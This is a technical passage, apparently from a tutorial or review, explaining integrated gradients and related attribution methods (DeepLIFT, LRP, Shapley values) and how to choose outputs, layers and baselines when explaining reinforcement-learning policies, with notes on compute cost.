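The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0, so the networks compute the same function. Both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

In network A, the input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is ½. DeepLIFT therefore attributes 3 × ½ = 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂. In network B, the input and output of the outer ReLU both go from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. The inner unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises by 2 when x₁ rises by 3, a ratio of ⅔, so DeepLIFT's attributions are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

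The discrepancy arises because DeepLIFT averages each unit's slope separately and then multiplies the averages, which generally gives a different result from averaging the product of the slopes. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the outer ReLU in network B is off for the first half, but DeepLIFT uses only the two endpoints, so its calculation does not account for this.

DeepLIFT violates sensitivity (b) in a variant of the same example. A network that computes A − B always outputs 0 and depends on neither input, but DeepLIFT would give attributions of −0.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂.

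DeepLIFT satisfies completeness in ordinary feed-forward networks, but Ancona and colleagues found that it doesn't in networks that multiply activations together, such as the LSTM, a recurrent network with multiplicative gates. Their formulation backpropagates a product's ordinary derivative at the input, so the product is counted twice, as with gradient × input. For the jumping agent, the attributions would be (3, 2), which sum to 5 instead of 3. This restriction affects many policies, because agents with memory often use LSTMs, and transformers multiply attention weights by values. In networks without such products, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT correlated very highly with integrated gradients.

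Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the value of the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share, its "relevance", among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

rᵢ = Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ / (Σₖ zⱼₖ + bⱼ)] rⱼ.

Here rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, zⱼᵢ is the activation of unit i times the weight connecting it to j, and bⱼ is the bias, a constant that unit j adds to its inputs. A small number ε in the denominator prevents division by zero and gives this version its name, ε-LRP.

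Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP with DeepLIFT as a method that handles sensitivity but breaks implementation invariance. Whether this is right depends on how LRP treats biases. If biases get no share of the relevance, LRP gives the same attributions as DeepLIFT for both networks, (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B. But Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP, in which biases take a share, is equivalent to gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, so it gives (3, −1) for both A and B, as implementation invariance requires. This version breaks completeness, because the attributions sum to 2 although the output is 1, with the bias receiving the remaining −1. It also breaks sensitivity (a), because a saturated feature can again get zero.

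Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, also fail on Network A because they discard negative signals when backpropagating through a ReLU. At (3, 1), raising x₂ lowers the output, so the signal sent back towards x₂ is negative and both methods give x₂ an attribution of zero.

### Other paths, and the origin in cost sharing

The proof of completeness works for any reasonably smooth path γ from baseline to input, not only for a straight line. The general formula is

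∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ] γᵢ′(α) dα,

where γᵢ′ is the speed at which feature i moves. Sundararajan and colleagues call attribution methods of this form path methods.

The total attribution is the same for every path, but how it is divided among the features depends on the path. In the worked example, suppose the saw comes close first and then the character speeds up. The path goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0), where F is 1, and then to (2, 1), where F is 3, so the attributions are (1, 2). If the character speeds up first, F stays at 0 until the saw approaches, and the attributions are (3, 0). Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the function x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). With x₁ on the horizontal axis, the credit for x₁ is the area under the path and the credit for x₂ is the area above it. The two areas always fill the unit square, and the straight line divides it equally between the features.

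Economists already had the formula for integrated gradients. In cost sharing, F(x) is the cost of a project that meets its participants' demands x₁, …, xₙ, and the problem is to divide that cost among them. A method from Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games* scales all demands up from zero in fixed proportions. Each participant pays for their own demand at its average marginal cost along the way. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this charge, known as the Aumann–Shapley charge, is exactly the integrated gradients formula with zero demand as the baseline.

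The Shapley value, from 1953, divides the bill differently. Participants join one at a time, each with their full demand, and pay whatever they add to the cost. The Shapley value is the average payment over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over all groups S of features that do not include i. For attribution, v(S) is the change in output when the features in S have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

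In the worked example, the two possible orders give (1, 2) and (3, 0). Their average is (2, 1), the same as integrated gradients. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the two methods give different results for min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller, so only x₁ has a non-zero derivative and integrated gradients give (1, 0). The Shapley calculation gives the full 1 to whichever feature is added last, because the minimum stays at 0 until both features have changed from the baseline, so the average is (½, ½).

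Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference between the two answers somewhat subjective. The difference matters for an agent that jumps only when two cues are both present. Integrated gradients assign credit to the cue that limited the response and none to the other cue, even though removing that other cue would reduce the output to 0. A reader of the map could easily conclude that the agent ignores the second cue.

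Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer an example that favours integrated gradients. The function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ depends far more steeply on x₁ than on x₂. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley value gives each feature half the credit, while integrated gradients give 100/101 of it to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂.

Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry, the dummy axiom and linearity. Integrated gradients can satisfy similar axioms because the proof covers only rules that rely solely on v, the outputs for inputs where each feature is fully present or fully absent, and integrated gradients use the values in between. Calculating Shapley values exactly for n features requires the outputs for up to 2ⁿ such inputs. This is impractical for the CoinRun agent, which takes 12,288 input numbers, although random sampling can approximate the result. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect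 that frames that mix real and baseline pixels may look unlike anything in the training data and so distort the attributions.

### The uniqueness claims and their counterexamples

Two claims that Sundararajan and colleagues made in 2017 turned out to be false as stated. The first was that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. The second was that integrated gradients are the only path method that preserves symmetry. If both were true, anyone who accepted these axioms would have little choice but to use integrated gradients, or an average over several paths such as the Shapley value.

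The claim about path methods relied on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved for cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, observed that the theorem assumes costs never fall when demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, where a feature can lower a logit. Friedman also considered only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction.

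Their counterexample uses F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path detours from (0, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (1, 0). On the first stretch, the output stays at 0 because x₁ is 0. On the second, raising x₁ increases the output from 0 to 1, and on the third, lowering x₂ returns it to 0. The attributions are (1, −1), which sum to 0, as completeness requires. This method satisfies all four axioms. But no monotone path, or average of monotone paths, could give a negative attribution here, because F never decreases when x₁ or x₂ rises. The result also makes no sense as an explanation, since x₂ is 0 in both the baseline and the input.

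The detour also shows that a method can satisfy completeness without satisfying sensitivity (a), contrary to what the 2017 paper implied. Completeness guarantees sensitivity (a) only if features with the same value in the baseline and the input get zero attribution, which monotone paths ensure but detours do not. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same misuse of cost-sharing theorems in two uniqueness claims from 2020. They left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths, if detours are allowed.

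An axiom called non-decreasing positivity rules out non-monotone paths. It says that if the output never falls when any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value, no feature may get a negative attribution. Together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b), this axiom leaves only monotone path methods and averages of them. The proof adds a linear function to a smooth F, steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing on a bounded region. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity allows the linear function's attributions to be subtracted. Lundstrom and colleagues extended the result to ReLU networks, provided that the paths do not run along kinks.

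Lerma and Lucas refuted the claim about symmetry. Symmetry preservation applies only when the two features have equal values in both the input and the baseline. A method can therefore follow the straight line in those cases and bend its path in all others. In a simple version from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, feature i moves along

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

For x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, ½), this path gives attributions of 0.4 and 0.1, while integrated gradients give each variable 0.25. Both methods preserve symmetry. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight-line paths because of it.

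Some methods used in practice also follow paths that are not straight. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a path that adapts to the network's gradients to reduce noise, and includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry. Two interchangeable features with equal values have equal gradients, so they move together. Sarpong and Commey's survey says the method does not preserve symmetry, which contradicts that proof. An adaptive path does generally lose linearity, because the path for a sum of two outputs need not match the path for either one. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still repeats the 2017 claim that only the straight path preserves symmetry for every function, although counterexamples had appeared years earlier.

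### Repairing the uniqueness claims

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restored uniqueness by adding stronger axioms. For path methods, the additional axiom needed is affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change. For example, if a model takes a temperature in Fahrenheit, converting the model and its inputs to Celsius should not change the temperature's attribution.

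This axiom extends symmetry preservation to features with different values. Every feature that differs between the baseline and the input can be expressed in new units, so that it equals 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. These features now have equal values, so symmetry preservation requires them to change together along the diagonal. Converting back to the original units stretches the diagonal but keeps it straight.

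Other combinations of axioms also lead to integrated gradients:

| Methods considered | Axioms that only integrated gradients satisfy |
|---|---|
| Monotone path methods | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All baseline methods | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All baseline methods | Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b), non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity |
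| Baseline methods for analytic functions | A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, and the baseline is zero, each feature's credit is proportional to its value. This rule is natural for investors who pool their money, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for machine learning. Symmetric monotonicity compares attributions per unit of change from the baseline. If one output is nowhere more sensitive to feature i than another output is to feature j, then i's attribution per unit for the first output cannot exceed j's for the second.

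The result in the last row applies only to analytic functions (smooth functions that a power series can represent), so it excludes ReLU networks. It starts from a rule for dividing credit in products of powers, as in the 100/101 example, and extends that rule to other functions by approximating them with polynomials. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since someone who preferred the Shapley value's equal split would reject the rule.

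These results are correct, but they support integrated gradients only as far as the added axioms are convincing. Affine scale invariance seems the easiest to accept for a robot whose sensors use different units. It is less obviously relevant to pixels, which all use the same scale. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and suggest using the less common axioms to judge where integrated gradients are appropriate.

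### What the axioms leave open

None of the axioms in the 2017 paper requires similar inputs to have similar attributions. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that integrated gradients change at a bounded rate if the network's gradient does, but may not in a network with ReLUs or maximums. Averaging the gradient along a line smooths out many of its jumps, but a line that runs close to a kink can end up on the other side of it after a tiny change to the input.

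The axioms also do not determine the baseline. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of path from the division of credit along it. They prove that, for a fixed path, the path integral is the only rule that satisfies completeness, linearity, a version of the dummy axiom and some technical conditions. The choice of path, including its starting point, needs a separate argument. They use optimal transport, the theory of moving one probability distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, to match each input with its own reference point. In the ideal case the resulting path is again a straight line, so the method reduces to integrated gradients with a different baseline.

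A different baseline can reverse the ranking of features. In the worked example, suppose we change the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which represents a saw at moderate distance and a character standing still. F is 1 at this baseline, so there are 2 units to divide. The line now consists of the points (1 + α, α), and the term min(x₁, 1) is constant along it. The average derivative is ½ for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, and both features move a distance of 1, so the attributions are (0.5, 1.5). The character's speed now ranks first, although only the baseline has changed. Both sets of attributions satisfy every axiom, but the first explains why the agent favours jumping more than it would with no saw nearby, while the second explains why it favours jumping more than it would if it were standing still with the saw further away.

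## Choosing the output, the layer and the baseline for a policy

In the worked example, changing the baseline reversed the ranking of the two features. For a policy, researchers also have to choose which output to explain and which layer's features to attribute it to. Each choice changes what the map measures, so two maps of the same frame can differ without either being wrong.

### Which output to explain

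The logit of the chosen action, the obvious output to attribute, can give misleading results because the softmax cancels anything added equally to every logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing the probabilities. Suppose a policy adds 5 to all its logits whenever the score display is lit. With a dark display as the baseline, integrated gradients would attribute 5 units of the jump logit to the display, although the display never affects what the agent does. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this trick to radically alter a classifier's heatmap for a picture of a soccer ball without changing the class probabilities.

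Subtracting one logit from another removes any shared term. The difference is also easy to interpret, because it equals the log-odds of the two actions:

z_jump − z_run = log [ π(jump | s) / π(run | s) ].

Attributing the difference between the scores for jumping and running shows why the agent favours jumping. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, developed such explanations for language models, to show why a model predicts a target word instead of an alternative, the "foil". *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) applies the same subtraction to several methods, including integrated gradients. Because integrated gradients are linear, researchers can subtract one action's map from the other's. With plain saliency, they have to subtract the gradients before taking absolute values.

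The explanation depends on the foil, the alternative that the chosen action is compared with. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), thirst explains why someone drank water rather than nothing, but not why they drank water rather than tea. Similarly, a saw ahead may explain why an agent jumps rather than runs, but not why it jumps right rather than straight up. The second most likely action is often a sensible foil because its probability may be only slightly lower than the chosen action's, as *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) points out. If several actions have the same effect, like the three CoinRun actions that do nothing, it makes sense to add their probabilities and use the log of the sum.

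*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) derives the foil from an auditor's question about a language-model agent, then ranks parts of the agent's history by the gradient of the contrast. Because gradients can highlight generic syntax, the method reweights the gradients by how closely each part matches the question in meaning. This may help the auditor, but the ranking then reflects similarity to the question as well as what the network responded to.

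The log-probability of an action compares it with all the alternatives at once:

log π(a | s) = z_a − log Σ_b exp(z_b).

The log-probability of the chosen action also removes terms shared by all the logits, but it cannot rise above 0. With two actions and a baseline where they are equally likely, it starts at −0.69. Raising the log-odds to 3 brings it to −0.05, and going on to 8 adds only 0.05. Features that turned a likely action into a near-certain one therefore get almost no credit. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) avoids this by subtracting a feature's average contribution across all the outputs from its contribution to the chosen one. The result does not level off, but it gives a very unlikely action as much weight as a close competitor. In experiments on classifiers, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High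 Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also found that integration-based methods work better on logits than on probabilities.

Attributing the value function shows which inputs raised or lowered the network's forecast of future reward. In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that explaining action outputs explains the neural network and not the agent, because different outputs can lead to the same reward. They propose explaining rewards instead. Attributing the value function only partly meets their objection, because the value is also a network output and may be a poor forecast of reward.

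Some agents, such as the one with the dueling network, have no separate policy output and rely on Q-values, which estimate the future reward for each action. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (2021) applies integrated gradients to a Q-value for an agent that trades assets. A Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is. If jumping has a Q-value of 0.9 and running has 0.8, attributions for the 0.9 will mostly concern the agent's good position, while attributions for the difference of 0.1 concern the choice of jumping over running.

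For a robot with continuous commands, the simplest output is one command, such as the steering angle. A positive attribution then means that the feature pushed the steering in the positive direction. To explain a whole movement, *STAR* (2026), a study of robot policies that take images and language as input, averages several predicted actions into one vector. It then projects that vector onto its own direction, which it holds fixed during differentiation. *STAR* computes plain gradients this way. With integrated gradients, the direction of the action for the actual input should be used at every point on the path. Suppose the arm moves left at speed 1 for the baseline and right at speed 1 for the input. With the direction fixed to the right, the attributions sum to 2. If the direction were updated at every point, they would sum to the change in speed, which is 0.

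### Pixels, state variables or hidden units

Pixel attributions show which parts of the frame received credit, but people still have to work out what those parts represent. Some policies receive named variables instead. Małota, Koperek and Funika (2023), in *Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management*, studied agents that add and remove virtual machines using seven measurements, such as processor use and waiting time. One agent removed a large machine even though processors were busy and jobs were queuing. Integrated gradients gave most of the credit to the two processor measurements. From this, the researchers could see which inputs to investigate, but not why the network had learned to respond to them in the wrong direction.

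Hidden units are a compromise for image-based policies, because there are often fewer of them than pixels and some respond to recognisable objects. Hilton and colleagues chose a hidden layer for the CoinRun agent. Integrated gradients work for any layer that carries all the information from input to output. Suppose the input x determines the hidden activations h, and h determines the output F. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves along a straight line and the activations trace a curve h(α). By the chain rule,

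dF/dα = Σⱼ (∂F/∂hⱼ)(dhⱼ/dα).

Integrating each term gives hidden unit j the credit

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ)(dhⱼ/dα) dα,

and these credits sum to F(x) − F(x′), just as they do for pixels. If a skip connection bypasses the layer, the sum leaves out whatever the connection carried.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call Cⱼ the conductance of the unit. They think of it as the amount of attribution that flows through the unit on its way from the inputs, and they also calculate how much of each pixel's credit passes through it. Their original computation was slow. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that conductance is a path integral over the hidden layer, which ordinary gradient software can approximate by

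Cⱼ ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂hⱼ at step k) × (hⱼ at step k − hⱼ at step k − 1).

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, prove the same for curved input paths.

Conductance has to multiply the derivative by the change in activation to get the sign of a unit's contribution right. If the output equals a unit's activation, and that activation falls from 0 to −1, the output falls by 1. Conductance gives the unit −1, while internal influence, an older measure that averages only the derivative, gives it +1.

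A simpler alternative is to draw a straight line between the two sets of activations. The total attribution stays the same, but its division among the units may change. Suppose a single input x rises from 0 to 1, two hidden units compute h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and the output is h₁h₂. Conductance follows the curve that the activations trace as x rises, and gives the units 1/3 and 2/3. The straight line gives each unit 1/2, but it passes through combinations such as h₁ = h₂ = 1/2, which no value of x produces.

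Evidence for conductance is mixed. On 100 photographs, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed single filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern) from a classifier and compared the drop in its score with several measures. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient × activation. They argue that removing one filter at a time resembles taking a derivative and so favours gradient × activation. When they trained small classifiers on the five filters that each measure ranked highest, conductance led by 69% to 57%. On a digit classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues reset a group of hidden units to their baseline values and compared the change in output with the units' total credit. Conductance predicted the change no better than a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation. They caution that this may not hold where saturation is severe.

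A good reason to choose a layer is that its units represent things an experimenter can identify and change in the game. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, consider explanations from all layers equally valid because the attributions add up correctly at each one, but that is a weaker test.

### Stacked frames and memory

Many game-playing policies receive several recent frames at once so they can detect motion. Each frame gets its own attributions, and researchers should look at these separately before adding them up. For example, if the network estimates a ball's speed by subtracting its previous position from its current one, the two positions have opposite effects on the estimate. Their attributions can cancel when added, leaving the map dark even though the network relies heavily on the ball. Małota and colleagues kept the time steps separate for an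 agent that received 15 of them, so their map has a value for every measurement at every step.

To isolate motion, one could build a baseline by copying the current frame into every slot. The current frame then gets zero attribution, and only differences between the earlier frames and the current one are credited.

A recurrent policy carries a memory state from step to step. If the memory is the same at both ends of the path, it gets zero credit, and the attributions cover only the effect of the current observation given that memory. The alternative is to treat memory as another input with its own baseline, such as its value at the start of an episode. Its credit then covers everything the agent has seen so far, but doesn't show which frame mattered.

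In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) looked for moments when the observation changes what a recurrent policy does next. They converted the trained network into a finite-state machine by restricting its memory and observation features to −1, 0 and 1. Most states in the Atari machines had only one successor. At the remaining states, called decision points, the observation determines which state comes next.

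To explain a decision, they took two real observations, o₁ and o₂, that led from the same decision point to different branches, and computed integrated gradients with o₁ as the input and o₂ as the baseline. As outputs, they used the observation features that differed between the two, measured just before rounding. For each such feature f, the attributions sum to f(o₁) − f(o₂). The final map averages their absolute values, so it shows which parts of the picture separated the branches but not in which direction.

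In Pong, one machine had a single decision point that mattered, which it reached once per round. The two observations there looked almost identical, and the map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each. The map had correctly identified the difference that selected the routine, but when Danesh and colleagues forced the agent to use the same routine every time, it still achieved the maximum score of 21.

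In all seven deterministic Atari games tested, the agents ignored the observations after pruning and scored just as well. But in cart-pole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, two decision points remained. The pole's angular velocity mattered most at these points, followed by its angle. Randomised Atari games produced machines that were too large and irregular to interpret easily.

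### What the baseline leaves out

Integrated gradients gives zero credit to any feature that matches its baseline value, so every baseline hides some features. If a game shows a black enemy on a grey floor, a black baseline gives every pixel of the enemy zero credit, however strongly the network reacts to it. A white baseline would give the enemy credit but none to white clouds.

For a policy with named variables, zero is often a meaningful value. The cart-pole state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An angle of 0 means that the pole is upright, not that the angle is missing. Suppose the log-odds of pushing right rather than left are 10θ + 3ω, where θ is the angle and ω the angular velocity, both positive to the right. An upright pole falling to the right at ω = 0.5 gives log-odds of 1.5. With the all-zero baseline, integrated gradients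 attributes all 1.5 to ω and nothing to θ. With a motionless pole leaning left at θ = −0.1 as the baseline, the log-odds rise from −1 to 1.5, and θ gets 1 of the 2.5 units for the change from leaning left to upright.

An all-zero baseline is a more serious problem for the value function. When the cart is centred and the pole is upright and still, all four variables are 0, so every variable gets zero credit in the safest possible state. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) makes the same point with a medical model. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but with a baseline of 0 it gets no credit for the model's prediction of high risk.

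Common baselines differ in what they compare and what they miss:

| Baseline | What the attributions compare | What gets little or no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Black frame | The picture and darkness | Black objects |
| Mean observation | This moment and an average one | Features at their average value |
| Blurred frame | Fine detail and its surroundings | Large areas of even colour |
| Earlier frame | Now and then | Anything that has not changed |
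| Many sampled observations | This moment and the agent's usual experience | Features whose effects cancel across samples |
| Zero activation | Active hidden units and an inactive layer | Hidden units that are off |

A mean frame may show a faint smear of every position an enemy has occupied, which the agent never sees in play. Even a realistic mean state can mislead. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tested integrated gradients on the Lorenz system, a simple model of chaotic motion, with the mean state as the baseline. All the variables appeared unimportant near the centre of the motion, where they were close to their means.

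Using an earlier frame as the baseline helps explain why the agent's action changed, such as why it is jumping now when it was running ten frames ago. But if an object has moved between the two frames, credit can appear both where it was and where it is now. In a scrolling game, this affects almost the entire picture. Painting a single object out of the current frame avoids the problem, but the object's total credit is then just F(x) − F(x′), which takes two forward passes and no gradients to compute.

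A zero baseline suits hidden layers with ReLUs in one respect, because zero activation suggests that nothing has been detected. However, it gives no credit to a unit that is off, even when that matters, as with the enemy detector in the earlier example. A mean-activation baseline can give such a unit credit. Cui and Fan also object that an all-zero layer may not correspond to any known input, and prefer to use the activations that a chosen baseline image produces in the network. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) uses zero or mean activations when analysing language models, and reports that its results are robust to the choice.

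### Shifted inputs and neutral outputs

A baseline also depends on how software encodes the observation. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) took a digit classifier with pixel values from 0 to 1 and built a second one for values from −1 to 0. They adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the shift, so both networks gave identical outputs for corresponding images. Plain gradients also matched, but integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline differed because 0 means black in the first network and white in the second. Using the darkest pixel value as the baseline solved this, but it failed when they shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, and the checkerboard appeared in the attributions.

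Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the reliability of integrated gradients depends on the baseline and the type of shift. Applying the shift m to the baseline as well restores the original result in both cases, since (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′. Their experiment is therefore mainly a warning against choosing a baseline by its numerical value without checking what that value represents. This is a risk in reinforcement learning, where software often subtracts the average observation before the input reaches the network. An all-zero baseline inserted after that step represents the average observation rather than a black frame.

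Researchers also disagree about whether the baseline's output matters. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and conveys no signal. They add the second condition because a tiny adversarial change can bring the score to zero while leaving the picture full of objects. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) similarly chooses a "null input" for which a robot model's output is about zero. Cui and Fan reject any condition on the output, because a network that locates objects outputs coordinates even for a black image. They choose the baseline from the input alone and explain only how the output differs from the baseline's output.

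A policy's action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a logit of zero has no special meaning, but equal logits for two actions mean that the policy is equally likely to choose either. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) recommend using as the baseline the nearest realistic point at which a classifier is undecided between two classes. Their search starts from a data point and repeatedly moves it towards examples of the less likely class, until both classes have a probability of 0.5. For an agent, this would mean finding a frame close to the current one where, for example, jumping and running are equally likely.

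Morasso and colleagues consider it an advantage that attributions from the nearest undecided point, where the score is zero, are positive, but this can conceal evidence against an action. For example, the linear score 6x₁ − 3x₂ equals 3 at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are 6 and −3. The nearest undecided point is (0.6, 1.2), and with that as the baseline, the attributions are 2.4 and 0.6. The second attribution is now positive because x₂ is lower than at the undecided point, even though raising x₂ still lowers the score. For a linear score above zero, no attribution from the nearest undecided point can be negative. Morasso and colleagues used only synthetic data with two classes in their experiments.

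### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients replace the single baseline with a distribution D of reference inputs:

EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ],

where each sample draws a baseline x′ from D and a position α evenly between 0 and 1. The attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output over D. If D consists of frames from the agent's own play and F is the log-odds of jumping, they explain why the agent favours jumping more than it usually does.

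Averaging over baselines removes the dependence on one arbitrary colour, but it does not always solve the cart-pole problem. If the sampled poles lean left and right equally often, the upright angle gets positive credit against some and equal negative credit against others, so its average credit is zero. Sampling only poles that lean left would reveal the angle's effect. Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients need more samples to converge than integrated gradients. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overstate the importance of irrelevant background.

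Sturmfels and colleagues also compared several baselines on 1,000 photographs by removing the highest-ranked pixels. Training images and uniform noise did well as baselines. A blurred baseline did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline's score depends partly on whether it matches the removal method. They did not declare any baseline the best.

The choice of baseline can have a large effect. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), integrated gradients on an image classifier scored 0.16 with a zero baseline, 0.27 with a mean image and 0.30 with a blurred one, on a measure where higher is better. The paper's own method, which follows a different path, varied only between 0.31 and 0.35. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found only a weak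 effect in a text classifier and chose a zero baseline. None of these experiments involved a policy, so the sensitivity of any given agent to the baseline has to be measured.

### A decision procedure

1. Write the question as a comparison, such as "Why does the agent jump rather than run here, compared with the same place without a saw?" The first comparison determines the output and the second determines the baseline.
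2. Use a difference between two logits for a choice between two actions, a log-probability for one action against all others, the value output for the forecast, and a single command or a fixed direction for continuous control.
3. Choose the layer whose features someone could identify and change in a later experiment. For stacked frames, keep the time steps separate. For a recurrent policy, state whether memory was held fixed.
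4. Pick a baseline that represents the alternative in the question, and pass it through the same preprocessing as the input. Report the output and the action probabilities at both ends of the path, since an agent that already prefers jumping at the baseline leaves little to explain.
5. List the features that barely differ between input and baseline. Their near-zero credit is not evidence that the network ignores them.
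6. Repeat the analysis with at least two other plausible baselines, which multiplies the cost accordingly. Add up the attributions within each object or variable, rank them, and report every large change in rank along with the features that stay near the top. If the black enemy ranks last with a black frame and first with a mean frame, report both results and move the enemy in the game to see whether the agent reacts.

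## Compute cost, and how to reduce it

Running the analysis with three baselines instead of one triples the work, and several other choices multiply it in the same way. For integrated gradients, the number of gradient evaluations (each one forward and one backward pass through the network) is

frames × outputs × baselines × noise copies × m,

where m, the step count, is the number of points on the path. Noise copies are noisy versions of a frame, for averaging as in SmoothGrad. Plain saliency takes only frames × outputs.

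Suppose a researcher wants to explain 1,000 frames of CoinRun. The network has ten outputs, so plain saliency takes 10,000 evaluations. Integrated gradients with one baseline and m = 50 take 500,000. Using 20 noise copies of each frame raises this to 10 million, and adding two more baselines raises it to 30 million.

Analysing hidden units can greatly increase the number of outputs. Dunion and Albrecht (2024), in *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras*, trained agents to control a robot arm using two or three cameras. One part of the network reduces each camera image to 50 numbers that should be similar for every camera, and another produces 50 numbers specific to that camera. To see which pixels each part relied on, they computed integrated gradients for each of the 100 numbers separately and weighted the results by each number's attribution for the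 policy's output. They averaged the squared attributions over five noisy copies of each image. At m = 50, this takes 100 × 5 × 50 = 25,000 evaluations per camera image.

The formula overstates the compute needed for several outputs, because they can share a forward pass. At each point on the path, ten outputs need one forward pass and ten backward passes, or 11 passes instead of 20.

### Arithmetic, elapsed time and memory

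The number of evaluations determines the amount of arithmetic, but the running time also depends on how much of that arithmetic runs in parallel. On a straight path, a program can calculate all the points in advance and send them through the network as one batch. A graphics processor works on the batch in parallel, so 50 points may take little longer than one if the network is small. Once the processor is fully occupied, the time rises in proportion to the number of points. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, found that the usual step counts for an image classifier are already above the number at which elapsed time begins to climb steeply.

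Batching takes more memory because the backward pass needs the activations of every layer at every point. In 32-bit precision, 50 copies of one CoinRun frame take up about 2.5 megabytes, so the copies for 1,000 frames would take up about 2.5 gigabytes, not counting activations. Processing a few frames at a time and keeping a running total of the gradients limits memory use without adding arithmetic.

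Adaptive paths lose most of the benefit of batching. In Guided Integrated Gradients, the gradient at each point determines where the next point lies, so the steps have to run one after another. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) report in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* that this makes each step substantially slower than a step of ordinary integrated gradients.

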